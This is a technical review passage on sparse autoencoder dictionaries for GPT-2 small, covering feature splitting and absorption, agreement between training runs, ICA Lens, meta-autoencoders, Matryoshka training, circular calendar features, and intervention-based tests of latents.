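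Bussmann and colleagues repeated the two steps to move from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages. Adding novel latents raised L0 and swapping lowered it again, and on average both reduced the error. They also tried collecting only the novel latents from each width and retraining the decoder, and called the result Frankenstein's SAE. With about 40,000 latents, it had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. But it used far more latents per token. At about 10,500 latents its L0 was 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288. An ordinary dictionary with a weaker penalty would also have a higher L0 and a lower error, so the experiment doesn't establish that the combined list is better. A commenter still thought it made sense to mix widths, because any one dictionary splits some features too finely and misses others that are too rare.

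A few latents appear at every width. One is the first-token latent, whose most common value was between 14.6 and 14.8 in all the layer 8 dictionaries that Gao and colleagues inspected by hand.

### Absorption

Splitting can also cause feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent has taken them over. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for words that start with L, and a wider one adds a latent for "lion". The new latent's direction can include the starting letter, and the general latent then fires on other L words but not on "lion".

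Absorption, like a single "French question" latent, lowers the sparsity penalty because one combined latent is penalized less than two separate ones. The explanation "words that start with L" would fit every strong example on the general latent's dashboard, and the dashboard would not show the exception.

The usual test uses first letters because the right answer is known for every word. In the *SAEBench* (2025) version, a linear probe first finds the direction in the model's activations that best indicates a given letter. The test then finds the latent that best identifies the letter on its own, and adds more latents as long as each improves accuracy by more than a set amount. It counts these added latents as splits. It records absorption on words where the chosen latents fail to capture the letter and other latents make up for it, judged by how far each latent points along the probe's direction.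 Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that top-k and JumpReLU dictionaries split features more often than ReLU ones by this benchmark's measure.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from other models. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries and found that none identified first letters as well as a linear probe. The letter latents in low-L0 dictionaries tended to be right when they fired but to miss many words, while those in high-L0 dictionaries missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. Tuning the dictionaries reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

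Dalili and Mahdavi compared ordinary GPT-2 dictionaries with a design that gives each feature a group of directions instead of one. The grouped design showed less absorption, including for families of related concepts, but reconstructed activations less well. Ordinary GPT-2 dictionaries therefore absorb features to some extent. The comparison doesn't give a rate for Bloom's or OpenAI's released suites, so it is unknown how many of their latents are affected by absorption.

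### A second training run

Training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on layer 9 of GPT-2 small with three seeds for each setting. Every run used the same 500 million tokens of web text, but the seed also determined their order. Before comparing two runs, the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity between decoder directions.

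They then computed the average cosine similarity of the paired directions and the average correlation between the paired latents' values on a sample of tokens. Both scores have a maximum of 1, which would mean that the two runs had learned the same dictionary in a different order.

| Width | L0, approximately | Correlation, ReLU | Correlation, top-k | Cosine, ReLU | Cosine, top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
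| 3,072 (4×) | 32 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 3,072 (4×) | 64 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 3,072 (4×) | 128 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 6,144 (8×) | 32 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 6,144 (8×) | 64 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 6,144 (8×) | 128 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 12,288 (16×) | 32 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 12,288 (16×) | 64 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 12,288 (16×) | 128 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

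ReLU dictionaries usually agree better than top-k ones, but much worse at the largest width and lowest L0. Dead latents explain most of that drop. In that setting, 7,243 of the 12,288 ReLU latents (about 59%) were dead, while no top-k latents were. If each dead latent contributed a correlation of zero, the live ones would average about 0.75, close to the top-k figure.

Bloom's dictionaries are 32 times as wide as the residual stream, and OpenAI's are 43 and 171 times as wide, so the table covers none of them. For top-k dictionaries with an L0 of 32, the correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.73 as the width quadruples. If the trend continues at greater widths, OpenAI's dictionaries probably agree less well than that from run to run.

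Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement with a stricter measure. They trained two top-k dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both paired it with the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for a Llama 3 8B dictionary with about 131,000 latents. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the others.

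These unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but many had good explanations. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words, and the cosine between the two latents was 0.10. By contrast, a latent for adverbs such as "often" had a partner with the same meaning and a cosine of 0.97. Any single run therefore misses latents that a person would find worth listing.

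Earlier results for GPT-2 small look far better. When Leask and colleagues compared layer 8 dictionaries of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. Their method allowed several latents to share one counterpart, but Paulo and Belrose found that this choice makes little difference. The activation function and the width matter more. In Paulo and Belrose's tests on GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than top-k ones. On Pythia, overlap fell with greater width or a higher *k* and rose with longer training. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of low overlap, because longer training increases both absorption and overlap.

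Training runs that perform similarly can still learn different latents. Braun and colleagues found that changing the seed had little effect on performance at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small with any of their three training methods, including plain end-to-end training, whose directions differ from run to run.

Comparing latents one at a time can also understate how much two runs agree. For the feature that fills a plane, one run might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn directions at 60, 180 and 300. Both can reproduce every point, but the closest directions have a cosine of only 0.5, so none of the latents would count as shared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found this kind of pattern in dictionaries for several models. Latents that did not reappear in other runs still reflected low-dimensional structure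 that did. These unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, and each had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. The stable latents carried most of the useful signal. On this evidence, disagreement between runs affects the number of latents in an inventory more than it affects the most important ones.

High agreement between runs wouldn't prove that they had found the right latents. Choi and colleagues generated artificial activations from known directions, and runs that agreed with each other had usually also found the true directions (a correlation of 0.90 across methods and settings). But in one hard setting, two runs of a method that selects latents one by one had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with each other and only 0.19 with the true directions.

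Part of the disagreement comes from the encoder, which has to choose all the latents in a single step. Choi and colleagues replaced it with a search for the best latent values on each token. For GPT-2 small at the largest width and an L0 of 32, this raised the correlation between runs from 0.73 with top-k to 0.78. At the smallest width and the same L0, the ordinary ReLU dictionary was still slightly more consistent, at 0.86 compared with 0.83.

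### ICA Lens, a different decomposition

Independent component analysis, a classical statistical method with a different objective, offers a further check. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses it to give a first look at a model's activations with less compute. Neuronpedia added ICA Lens for GPT-2 small in November 2026.

The starting point is that a direction with a specific meaning should be near zero on most tokens and large on a few. A random direction mixes many such signals, so its values follow something closer to a normal distribution. ICA looks for the directions whose values are least normal:

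1. Rescale every activation to length 1, so that a few very long ones don't dominate.
2. Subtract the average, and transform the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Rotate the coordinates until their distributions are as far from normal as possible.

The method doesn't reward sparse reconstruction, but it recovers many of the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. It also finds some that no single latent captures well. Its components often respond to a set of tokens related to a concept, whereas a latent responds to a few particular tokens. These broad components were more common in deeper layers, which agrees with the change from token to context in Bloom's suite.

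A rotation can't produce more components than there are dimensions, so ICA Lens lists at most 768 per layer of GPT-2 small, compared with 24,576 latents in Bloom's autoencoders. If superposition is real, 768 is far too few to list every feature. But a component can take negative values, so one component can represent a quantity for which an autoencoder needs two opposite latents.

ICA also has stability problems. With a million activations, a basic version converged on only two of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. Liu and Han raised this to ten by rescaling the activations and accepting a fit once most components had settled. If a layer still fails, they retry with half as many components, so the number of components for a layer can depend on how many could be fitted. They warn in their model card, *ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* (2026), that component numbers are specific to one layer and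 one fit. They recommend ICA as a complement to sparse autoencoders, which remain better suited to fine detail.

### Choosing a level of detail

A list of latents can depend on the chosen level of detail and still be useful, just as a short catalogue of animal families and a longer one of species can both be correct. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

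Tests on Bloom's series support choosing a dictionary's width by task. Leask and colleagues used single latents to classify texts from eight datasets, covering properties such as language and the sentiment of reviews. Accuracy rose with width for some datasets but not for others. They also removed up to 50 latents to try to erase one concept while leaving others intact. Wider dictionaries generally did worse at this, though not at every step up in width. This would be expected from splitting, since 50 latents cover less of a concept once it is split among many.

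This defence works when a latent in a wider dictionary is a more specific version of one in a narrower dictionary. It doesn't help when a general latent fails to activate on "lion", or when two runs of the same width divide a plane along different lines, because neither is a difference in detail. It also doesn't support claims that a feature is absent, since a search of the 768-latent dictionary would find nothing for "make sure".

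## Whether a latent is a single unit

Even a latent that appeared at every width and in every training run might not correspond to one feature. It might combine several features, like the "French question" latent, so that a list of latents would leave out the separate features. Or several latents might share one feature, and the list would count it more than once. Researchers have found signs of both problems in GPT-2 small.

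### Taking a latent apart

In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) looked for bundled features by training a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the decoder directions of a first. The meta-autoencoder's latents are called meta-latents.

They expected some latents to combine several properties because some properties nearly always occur together. For example, text about Albert Einstein usually involves science, fame and Germany. Even if GPT-2 small represents these separately, the sparsity penalty favours a single Einstein latent whose direction combines all three.

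The meta-autoencoder never sees any text. Each training example is one decoder direction *d<sub>i</sub>*, which it rewrites as

$$\hat{d}_i = c + \sum_j a_{ij}\, m_j$$

Here *m<sub>j</sub>* is the direction of meta-latent *j*, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is how strongly latent *i* uses it. Training minimises the average of ‖*d<sub>i</sub>* − *d̂<sub>i</sub>*‖² while limiting the number of *a<sub>ij</sub>* above zero to an average of four per latent. The BatchTopK rule lets some latents use more meta-latents than others.

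The first dictionary was the 49,152-latent one from Bloom's width series, for the input of block 8. The meta-autoencoder had 2,304 meta-latents, three times the number of dimensions in the stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that the meta-autoencoder explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition misses nearly half of what distinguishes the latents from each other.

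For latent 11329, which fires on references to Einstein, the meta-autoencoder gave six parts:

| Meta-latent | Strength |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The parts are easy to recognise, but they leave much of the Einstein direction unexplained. If the six directions had length 1 and were at right angles, they would make up only 37% of its squared length. Real meta-latents overlap, so this figure is rough. Bussmann and colleagues accept that the remainder may represent something unique to Einstein, or may itself have parts. They also note that Einstein worked mainly on relativity and quantum mechanics, which are rarer topics, and not on electricity.

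To test the decompositions more widely, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while random guessing would get 20%. The test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. The description of each meta-latent also drew on the latents that use it, including the correct answer.

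A second meta-autoencoder, trained on all eight dictionaries in the width series, shows how one latent splits. In the dictionary with 24,576 latents, one latent fires on "talk" and uses a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. At twice the width, seven latents replace it. The one for "talk" as a noun adds a meta-latent for verbs used as nouns, and the one for "talk" at the start of a sentence adds a meta-latent for commands. Bussmann and colleagues suspect that the training data partly explain this pattern. Directions from narrow dictionaries recur at several widths, so the meta-autoencoder is more likely to learn separate meta-latents for them.

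### Parts or correlations

A sparse decomposition can also reflect correlations between features. Suppose the Einstein direction points partly towards the German one. GPT-2 small may activate a "German" feature whenever the text is about Einstein, or the two may be separate features with similar directions because similar words tend to follow them. The meta-autoencoder receives the same direction in both cases, so it returns the same parts.

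A commenter on the post made the related objection that even an ideal dictionary might have a smaller, slightly inaccurate decomposition if the meta-autoencoder could ignore rare features without losing much accuracy. One author replied that a meta-autoencoder would find nothing in an ideal dictionary, because no structure would relate its features, but was unsure whether such a dictionary was possible or desirable. The reply depends on the model's own features pointing in unrelated directions, which the circular arrangements described below give some reason to doubt.

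The main evidence for the meta-latents comes from narrower dictionaries, which learn from activations instead of decoder directions. Many meta-latents have no close match in the 49,152-latent dictionary, but these often have one in the 3,072-latent dictionary, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from narrower dictionaries and retrained just the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse.

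The Einstein latent shows the same pattern. The latents closest to it in the 3,072-latent dictionary include ones for science, prominent figures, Germany and astronomy. The closest in its own dictionary include one for Thomas Edison, which represents a similar person rather than a property of Einstein.

The meta-latents are therefore unlikely to be artefacts of the second round of training. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a narrow dictionary is trained on the same text and may pick up the same correlations. The two methods also often link different latents. Bussmann and colleagues linked latents that shared a meta-latent, then separately linked latents that resembled the same latent in the narrow dictionary. The two networks had equal numbers of links, but only about 29% in common.

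Changing the model's behaviour is a better test. The wide dictionary has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent made GPT-2 small predict France, French, Europe and the euro in sentences about Tokyo. Bussmann and colleagues then replaced only three of Tokyo's meta-latents with one of Paris's, which is associated with Romance languages. The model predicted French and the euro, but still predicted Japan and Asia for Tokyo's location.

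This suggests that some of the parts have separate effects, but the evidence is thin. Bussmann and colleagues found the edit by trying every combination of meta-latents, and some sets of attributes could not be changed separately. The edit reduced the model's probability for "Japan" from about 330 times that for "France" to less than three times. One edit that moved Tokyo to France used a meta-latent for words containing "-us", which is hard to interpret as part of Paris.

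### Matryoshka dictionaries

Another approach is to train the dictionary so that general latents survive in the first place. A Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation on their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - c - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

*M* is a list of dictionary sizes, for example 1,000, 5,000 and 24,576. If "blue" is among the first 1,000 latents and "blue square" comes later, "blue" still has to fire on blue squares, or the smallest dictionary would reconstruct them badly. This requirement should discourage absorption.

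Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on the input of block 7 of GPT-2 small, using the same number of decoder directions (24,576) and training tokens (300 million) as Bloom's suite. Besides first letters, they measured absorption for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours. They compared the Matryoshka dictionaries with two other kinds and with their own grouped design, which gives each unit six directions. The table shows average absorption, so lower is better.

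| Design | First letters, L0 of 60 | First letters, L0 of 120 | Concept families, L0 of 60 | Concept families, L0 of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 11.6% | 21.7% | 49.2% | 52.7% |
| BatchTopK | 9.1% | 25.3% | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Matryoshka | 17.9% | 37.5% | 32.0% | 46.4% |
| Grouped | 10.7% | 11.3% | 5.5% | 23.9% |

On this model, Matryoshka training reduced absorption for concept families at these two sparsity levels but increased it for first letters. This may be because a word's first letter accounts for too little of an activation for the earliest latents to represent it. The reduction for concept families at an L0 of 120 is uncertain, since the top-k result had a standard deviation of 18 points across seeds. At an L0 of 240, Matryoshka dictionaries had more concept-family absorption than top-k ones.

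The grouped design did best on concept families, but the test scores a whole group as one unit, which gives that design an advantage over designs scored one latent at a time.

### Circles of days, months and years

The opposite problem arises when a feature needs more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define such a feature as one whose value is a point in a space of several dimensions, and which nobody can divide into simpler features. It is reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet one of two conditions:

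- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude could be an example.
- The parts never occur together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog.

A position on a circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), so knowing the first leaves at most two possible values for the second, and on most of the circle both are nonzero. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues use two scores that measure how close a feature *f* comes to being reducible:

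$$S(f) = \min I(a; b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one part helps predict the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. The second score is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band, with *ε* = 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high *S* and a low *M*.

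Because the sparsity penalty can split a circle among many latents, Engels and colleagues expected those latents to have similar directions, and used that to search Bloom's suite:

1. Group the latents in a dictionary by the similarity of their decoder directions.
2. Reconstruct activations using only the latents in one group, ignoring tokens on which none of them fires.
3. Find the directions along which these reconstructions vary most, and look at them in pairs for shapes such as circles.

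"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports groups of latents at layer 7 that arrange the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in calendar order around a circle. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first is the overall strength of the signal, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues had picked out these groups by eye, but the groups also scored highly. Out of 1,000 groups, days ranked 9th, months 28th and years 15th. A second way of combining the scores moved months down to 105th, so the exact ranks mean little. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and did not know whether the method had missed some or few existed.

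Their experiments don't show that GPT-2 small uses these circles for calendar arithmetic. The model correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Guessing a day or month at random would get about 7 and 12 right. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better, and editing their circular representations changed their answers.

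However, circles of months recur in different models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) cite these circles as a reason to compare how features are arranged, even when two models' dictionaries contain different latents.

### Seven states or a continuous ring

The seven weekdays can lie on a circle without the positions between them meaning anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether those positions do in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the GPT-2 family. They moved an early activation around the weekday ring in equal steps. Llama's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as if it were switching between seven states.

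Gupta and colleagues also looked for text that would fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" moved Mistral's representation of a day towards the previous or next one. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in Llama, but clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving the activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted.

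If GPT-2 small behaves the same way, one latent for each day of the week may be a reasonable description. But the seven latents would still leave out the order of the days, which is a fact about how their directions relate to each other.

### Calendar latents at layer 8

*Calendar feature geometry in GPT 2 layer 8 residual stream* examined the same concepts across Bloom's width series. The dictionary with 768 latents has one latent for all days of the week. The one with 98,304 has ten, of which seven each fire on a single day and three fire on every day.

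The three all-day latents are active for every day of the week. If a dictionary had divided a ring into three directions that span its plane, we would expect each latent to be inactive for the days on the opposite side. The single-day latents from different dictionaries cluster by day, so the division into single days is fairly stable across widths.

Months follow a similar pattern, but years fit it less well. Only the widest dictionaries have more than a few latents for single years. Most year latents cover a range of years or some other set, such as years at the start and end of decades. When the analysis includes these broader latents, the years appear in order around a curve.

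Many latents that aren't about years also fall in rough chronological order along this curve. A latent for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which come before one for Donald Trump. The order is imperfect, with "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same time. The labelled examples also include only latents that a person could date. The timeline is in the arrangement of the latents and no single latent corresponds to it, so someone reading the dictionary as a list would miss it.

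Finding such structures automatically is difficult. A clustering method recovered the single-year latents but not the days or months, and most of its clusters had no interpretable arrangement. Labels are not much help either. Neuronpedia gives latents 2973 and 8093, from the same layer 8 dictionary, the label "dates and time periods". Newer labels suggest that the first concerns early or late parts of a month or year and the second specific dates and times, but neither latent's page shows whether the two belong to a larger feature.

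### Why single directions multiply

The covering argument introduced earlier gives a lower bound on how many single directions a feature with several dimensions needs. Dalili and Mahdavi derive it by considering all the values of a *d*-dimensional feature that have length *t*:

1. Any *k* directions can produce only points in a space of at most *k* dimensions. With *k* < *d*, they reconstruct to within an error *ε* only the points close to that space.
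2. Those points take up a share of the sphere of possible values that is at most proportional to (*ε*/*t*)<sup>*d*−*k*</sup>.
3. A dictionary with *N* directions offers at most *kN<sup>k</sup>* ways to choose up to *k* of them.
4. Together, these choices have to cover the feature's whole range, so *N<sup>k</sup>* must be at least a constant times (*t*/*ε*)<sup>*d*−*k*</sup>.

Taking the *k*th root gives the bound, with exponent (*d* − *k*)/*k*. For a ten-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound by 512 if only one latent may fire, by 16 if two may, and by 2 if five may. If ten may fire, ten directions are enough for perfect reconstruction, or eleven if latents can't be negative.

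Dalili and Mahdavi illustrate the one-latent case with 726 reconstructions of time-related content from a GPT-2 small dictionary. Ten dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance in these reconstructions. For each reconstruction, they chose the best single direction out of *N* time-related decoder directions and scaled it to fit. The largest error fell slowly as *N* grew. In theory, doubling *N* for a ten-dimensional feature lowers the error by only about 7%.

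This example doesn't show that GPT-2 small has a ten-dimensional feature for time. Days, months and years could each have their own circle, which would take six dimensions, plus more for the strength of each signal. Real dictionaries can also use several latents for the same concept on one token. And the bound assumes the feature takes a continuous range of values. If the days of the week are seven separate states, seven directions cover them exactly.

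In a test on artificial activations, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the number of latents used to represent one feature can grow sharply under the top-k rule too. Four features, each with up to 16 dimensions, were active at a time. With 64 latents active at a time, a top-k dictionary used about 32 latents to represent a typical 16-dimensional feature. With 32 active at a time, as in OpenAI's suite, it used about 647 and still explained less than half of the variance within the feature. Four-dimensional features needed about eight latents in both cases.

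Bloom's layer 7 dictionary also shows signs of redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped its decoder directions by similarity and counted how many dimensions explained 80% of the variance in each group. The median group had 2.18 times as many latents as dimensions. Some of this gap comes from the method, because a group of similar directions usually needs fewer dimensions than it has members. The ratio is therefore not an estimate of how often Bloom's dictionary duplicates features.

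Their grouped dictionaries avoid much of the division by activating several directions together. In one of them, a single group responds to days, months, years and seasons. A classifier using one group for each concept family identified the particular member, such as which weekday, 86.2% of the time. The best other design reached 68.9% with up to six separate latents. But the groups were harder to describe in words, and the directions inside a group don't necessarily have meanings of their own.

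### Latents that fire together

Firing patterns might help identify latents that belong to the same feature, but they can also miss such latents or group unrelated ones. The seven single-day latents lie close to a common plane, yet they should rarely fire on the same token. In the widest layer 8 dictionary, the Monday latent and the three all-day latents should all fire on the word "Monday". Those four might be parts of one weekday feature, or they might represent a general feature and a specific one that both apply. Latents for unrelated features can also fire together because their subjects often appear in the same text.

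Choi and colleagues treat similar latents that fire together as a sign of redundancy. During training, they compare each active latent with the most similar other latent active on the same input. If the cosine *s* between the two latents' directions exceeds a margin *μ*, they add a penalty based on (*s* − *μ*)². The penalty does not apply to similar latents that never fire together, so it would not remove the single-day latents.

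A dictionary can still represent a plane efficiently under such a penalty. The three directions at 120 degrees described earlier incur no penalty, because the cosine between any two is −0.5. The penalty would discourage two nearly parallel latents from both activating on the same token, whether they are duplicates or represent two different features with similar directions.

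## Tests of latents on tasks GPT-2 small performs

A latent can correlate with a property without GPT-2 small using it to represent that property. Suppose a latent fires on "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille". It correlates with France, but also with Europe and with cities in general. If the model uses it to represent France, changing its value should change the model's answers about a city's country but not its continent. Gao and colleagues' general probes and ablations, described earlier, don't test labels in this way.

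Researchers mainly use three interventions. Ablation removes a latent's contribution from the activations, usually by subtracting the latent's value times its decoder direction. Steering, also available on Neuronpedia's pages, strengthens a latent to see whether the output moves towards what the latent's label describes. An interchange intervention gives chosen latents the values they would have on a different input.

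### A city's country and continent

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) uses interchange interventions to test whether the released dictionaries represent a city's country separately from its continent. If they do, replacing the values of some latents for Toronto with their values for Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

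They used 40 cities, each a single token, whose country and continent GPT-2 small could name after seeing five worked examples. Pairing every city with every city gave 1,600 interventions for each attribute, of which they kept 20% for testing. For each dictionary and attribute, they trained a mask *m* that decides which latents to swap at the city token:

$$z = (1 - \sigma(m/T))\, z_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T)\, z_{\text{source}}$$

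Here *z*<sub>base</sub> holds the latent values for the original city and *z*<sub>source</sub> holds those for the other city. During training, *T* falls from 10 to 0.1, which turns a partial swap into a choice between the two values. A latent with *m* = 1 is 52% swapped at the start of training and almost entirely swapped at the end.

Chaudhary and Geiger compared OpenAI's suite, Bloom's suite and both kinds of end-to-end dictionary from Braun and colleagues. As a baseline, they trained masks on the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. As an upper reference point, they used distributed alignment search, a supervised method that uses the correct answers to learn a rotation of the stream, so that some of the rotated coordinates carry only the country or only the continent.

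The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the targeted attribute and one for preserving the other:

| | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised rotation | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Stream coordinates | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
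| End-to-end, two kinds | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 40 and 39 |

The supervised rotation scores about 95 throughout the first seven layers, so GPT-2 small keeps the two facts in separable directions. A dictionary whose latents spanned those directions could score equally well. No dictionary scored close to that, and only OpenAI's scored about as well as the plain coordinates across the layers.

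The coordinates are also a weak baseline. To change the country at layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the coordinates, which changed the country correctly 96% of the time but kept the continent correct only 46% of the time. To change the continent, it swapped 12%, which preserved the country 97% of the time but changed the continent correctly only 48% of the time. Swapping every coordinate in the first case and none in the second would give similar results if slightly under half of the city pairs share a continent. OpenAI's dictionary shows a similar pattern, with 95% for the country and 51% for the continent when the country is the target, so its score of 73 is little evidence that it separates the two facts.

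Bloom's scores may be too low. Chaudhary and Geiger intervened on the stream after each block, but Bloom's dictionaries take the stream before each block as input. If they matched dictionaries to layers by label, they applied Bloom's one block too late. Their reconstruction errors also suggest a fault. At layer 10, the squared error on city tokens was about 530,000 for Bloom's dictionary and 3,300 for OpenAI's. The gap was much smaller at layers 1 and 5, where Bloom's error was about 3.6 and 1.5 times OpenAI's. In Yin and colleagues' figures, the two suites have nearly equal errors at the one point where they can be compared.

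Two results for one end-to-end dictionary are also hard to reconcile. GPT-2 small kept 1% of its country answers when run on the dictionary's layer 1 reconstructions, yet interventions with the same dictionary changed the country correctly 86% of the time. The most reliable result is the gap between the supervised rotation and OpenAI's dictionary.

### Editing names in a sentence

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others reduce attention to it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

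Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, took advantage of how well researchers understand this task. They described each prompt by three variables: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and the order of the two names. For each value *v* of a variable, they built a direction by averaging activations:

$$u_v = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{value } v) - \text{mean}(x)$$

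To replace Mary with Anna, they subtract *u*<sub>Mary</sub> and add *u*<sub>Anna</sub>. After such edits, the model predicted the same token in at least 80% of cases as when they inserted the real activations from a prompt with the new value. Three directions per activation are therefore enough to describe and control most of what matters for this task.

They compared these directions with sparse autoencoders they trained on the attention heads' queries, keys, values and outputs. The results therefore test the general approach, not Bloom's or OpenAI's residual-stream suites. They trained one group of autoencoders on prompts for this task and the other on OpenWebText.

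The test of control ignored labels so that it would not penalise dictionaries for using different concepts. For each prompt, an algorithm could remove and add up to a set number of latents, chosen to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the changed prompt. In dictionaries trained on the task, editing two to six latents could change the name order and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Dictionaries trained on OpenWebText often required edits to 32 or more latents, and the edits sometimes discarded almost the whole reconstruction. Editing these dictionaries controlled the model about as well as editing task-trained dictionaries whose decoder directions were random and fixed.

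Many latents in the OpenWebText dictionaries nevertheless had good explanations in terms of the names and their order, which fitted the known role of each head. So even when we can accurately describe when a latent fires, it may not be useful for controlling the model. However, the dictionaries were not especially good, since Makelov and colleagues did not tune them thoroughly, and most of those trained on OpenWebText recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss relative to average activations.

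Two failures in the task-trained dictionaries matter more for an inventory. The query of one name-mover head carries both the subject's name and the indirect object's, and removing either changes the model's preference for the correct name by a similar amount. But the dictionaries learned latents for many indirect objects and few subjects. The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues weakened them, more subject latents appeared. So a dictionary can miss information the model uses because the same activation contains a slightly stronger signal.

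In the other failure, the dictionaries often split name order, which has only two values, among ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Training with different data and seeds produced similar latents more often than chance would, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in a simplified model with two clusters of activations, a suitable random dictionary with enough latents has a lower training loss than an ideal dictionary with two, for any strength of the L1 penalty.

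### A latent that predicts failure

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* studied the same task with Bloom's layer 8 dictionary. It ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts generated from lists of names, places and eight objects, and averaged each latent's value over the last three tokens. The model succeeded on 239 prompts and failed on 61. The values of 146 latents differed significantly between the two groups after correction for the number of tests.

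Latent 17491 differed most, averaging 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. It was responding to ordinary keys here, although Neuronpedia's labels for it mention encryption and cryptographic keys. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone handed over "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255.

A representation of cryptography may have interfered with the choice of name. To test this, the study ablated the latent at every token of the 45 prompts, which should have raised accuracy if the latent caused the failures. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. The latent predicts failure because it detects the word, but removing it doesn't restore the right answer. Several latents may share the effect, or the interference may already have happened in an earlier block.

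The model may not have confused the two people. Any first word other than the correct name counts as a failure, including "the", which is a natural continuation of "gave the keys to".

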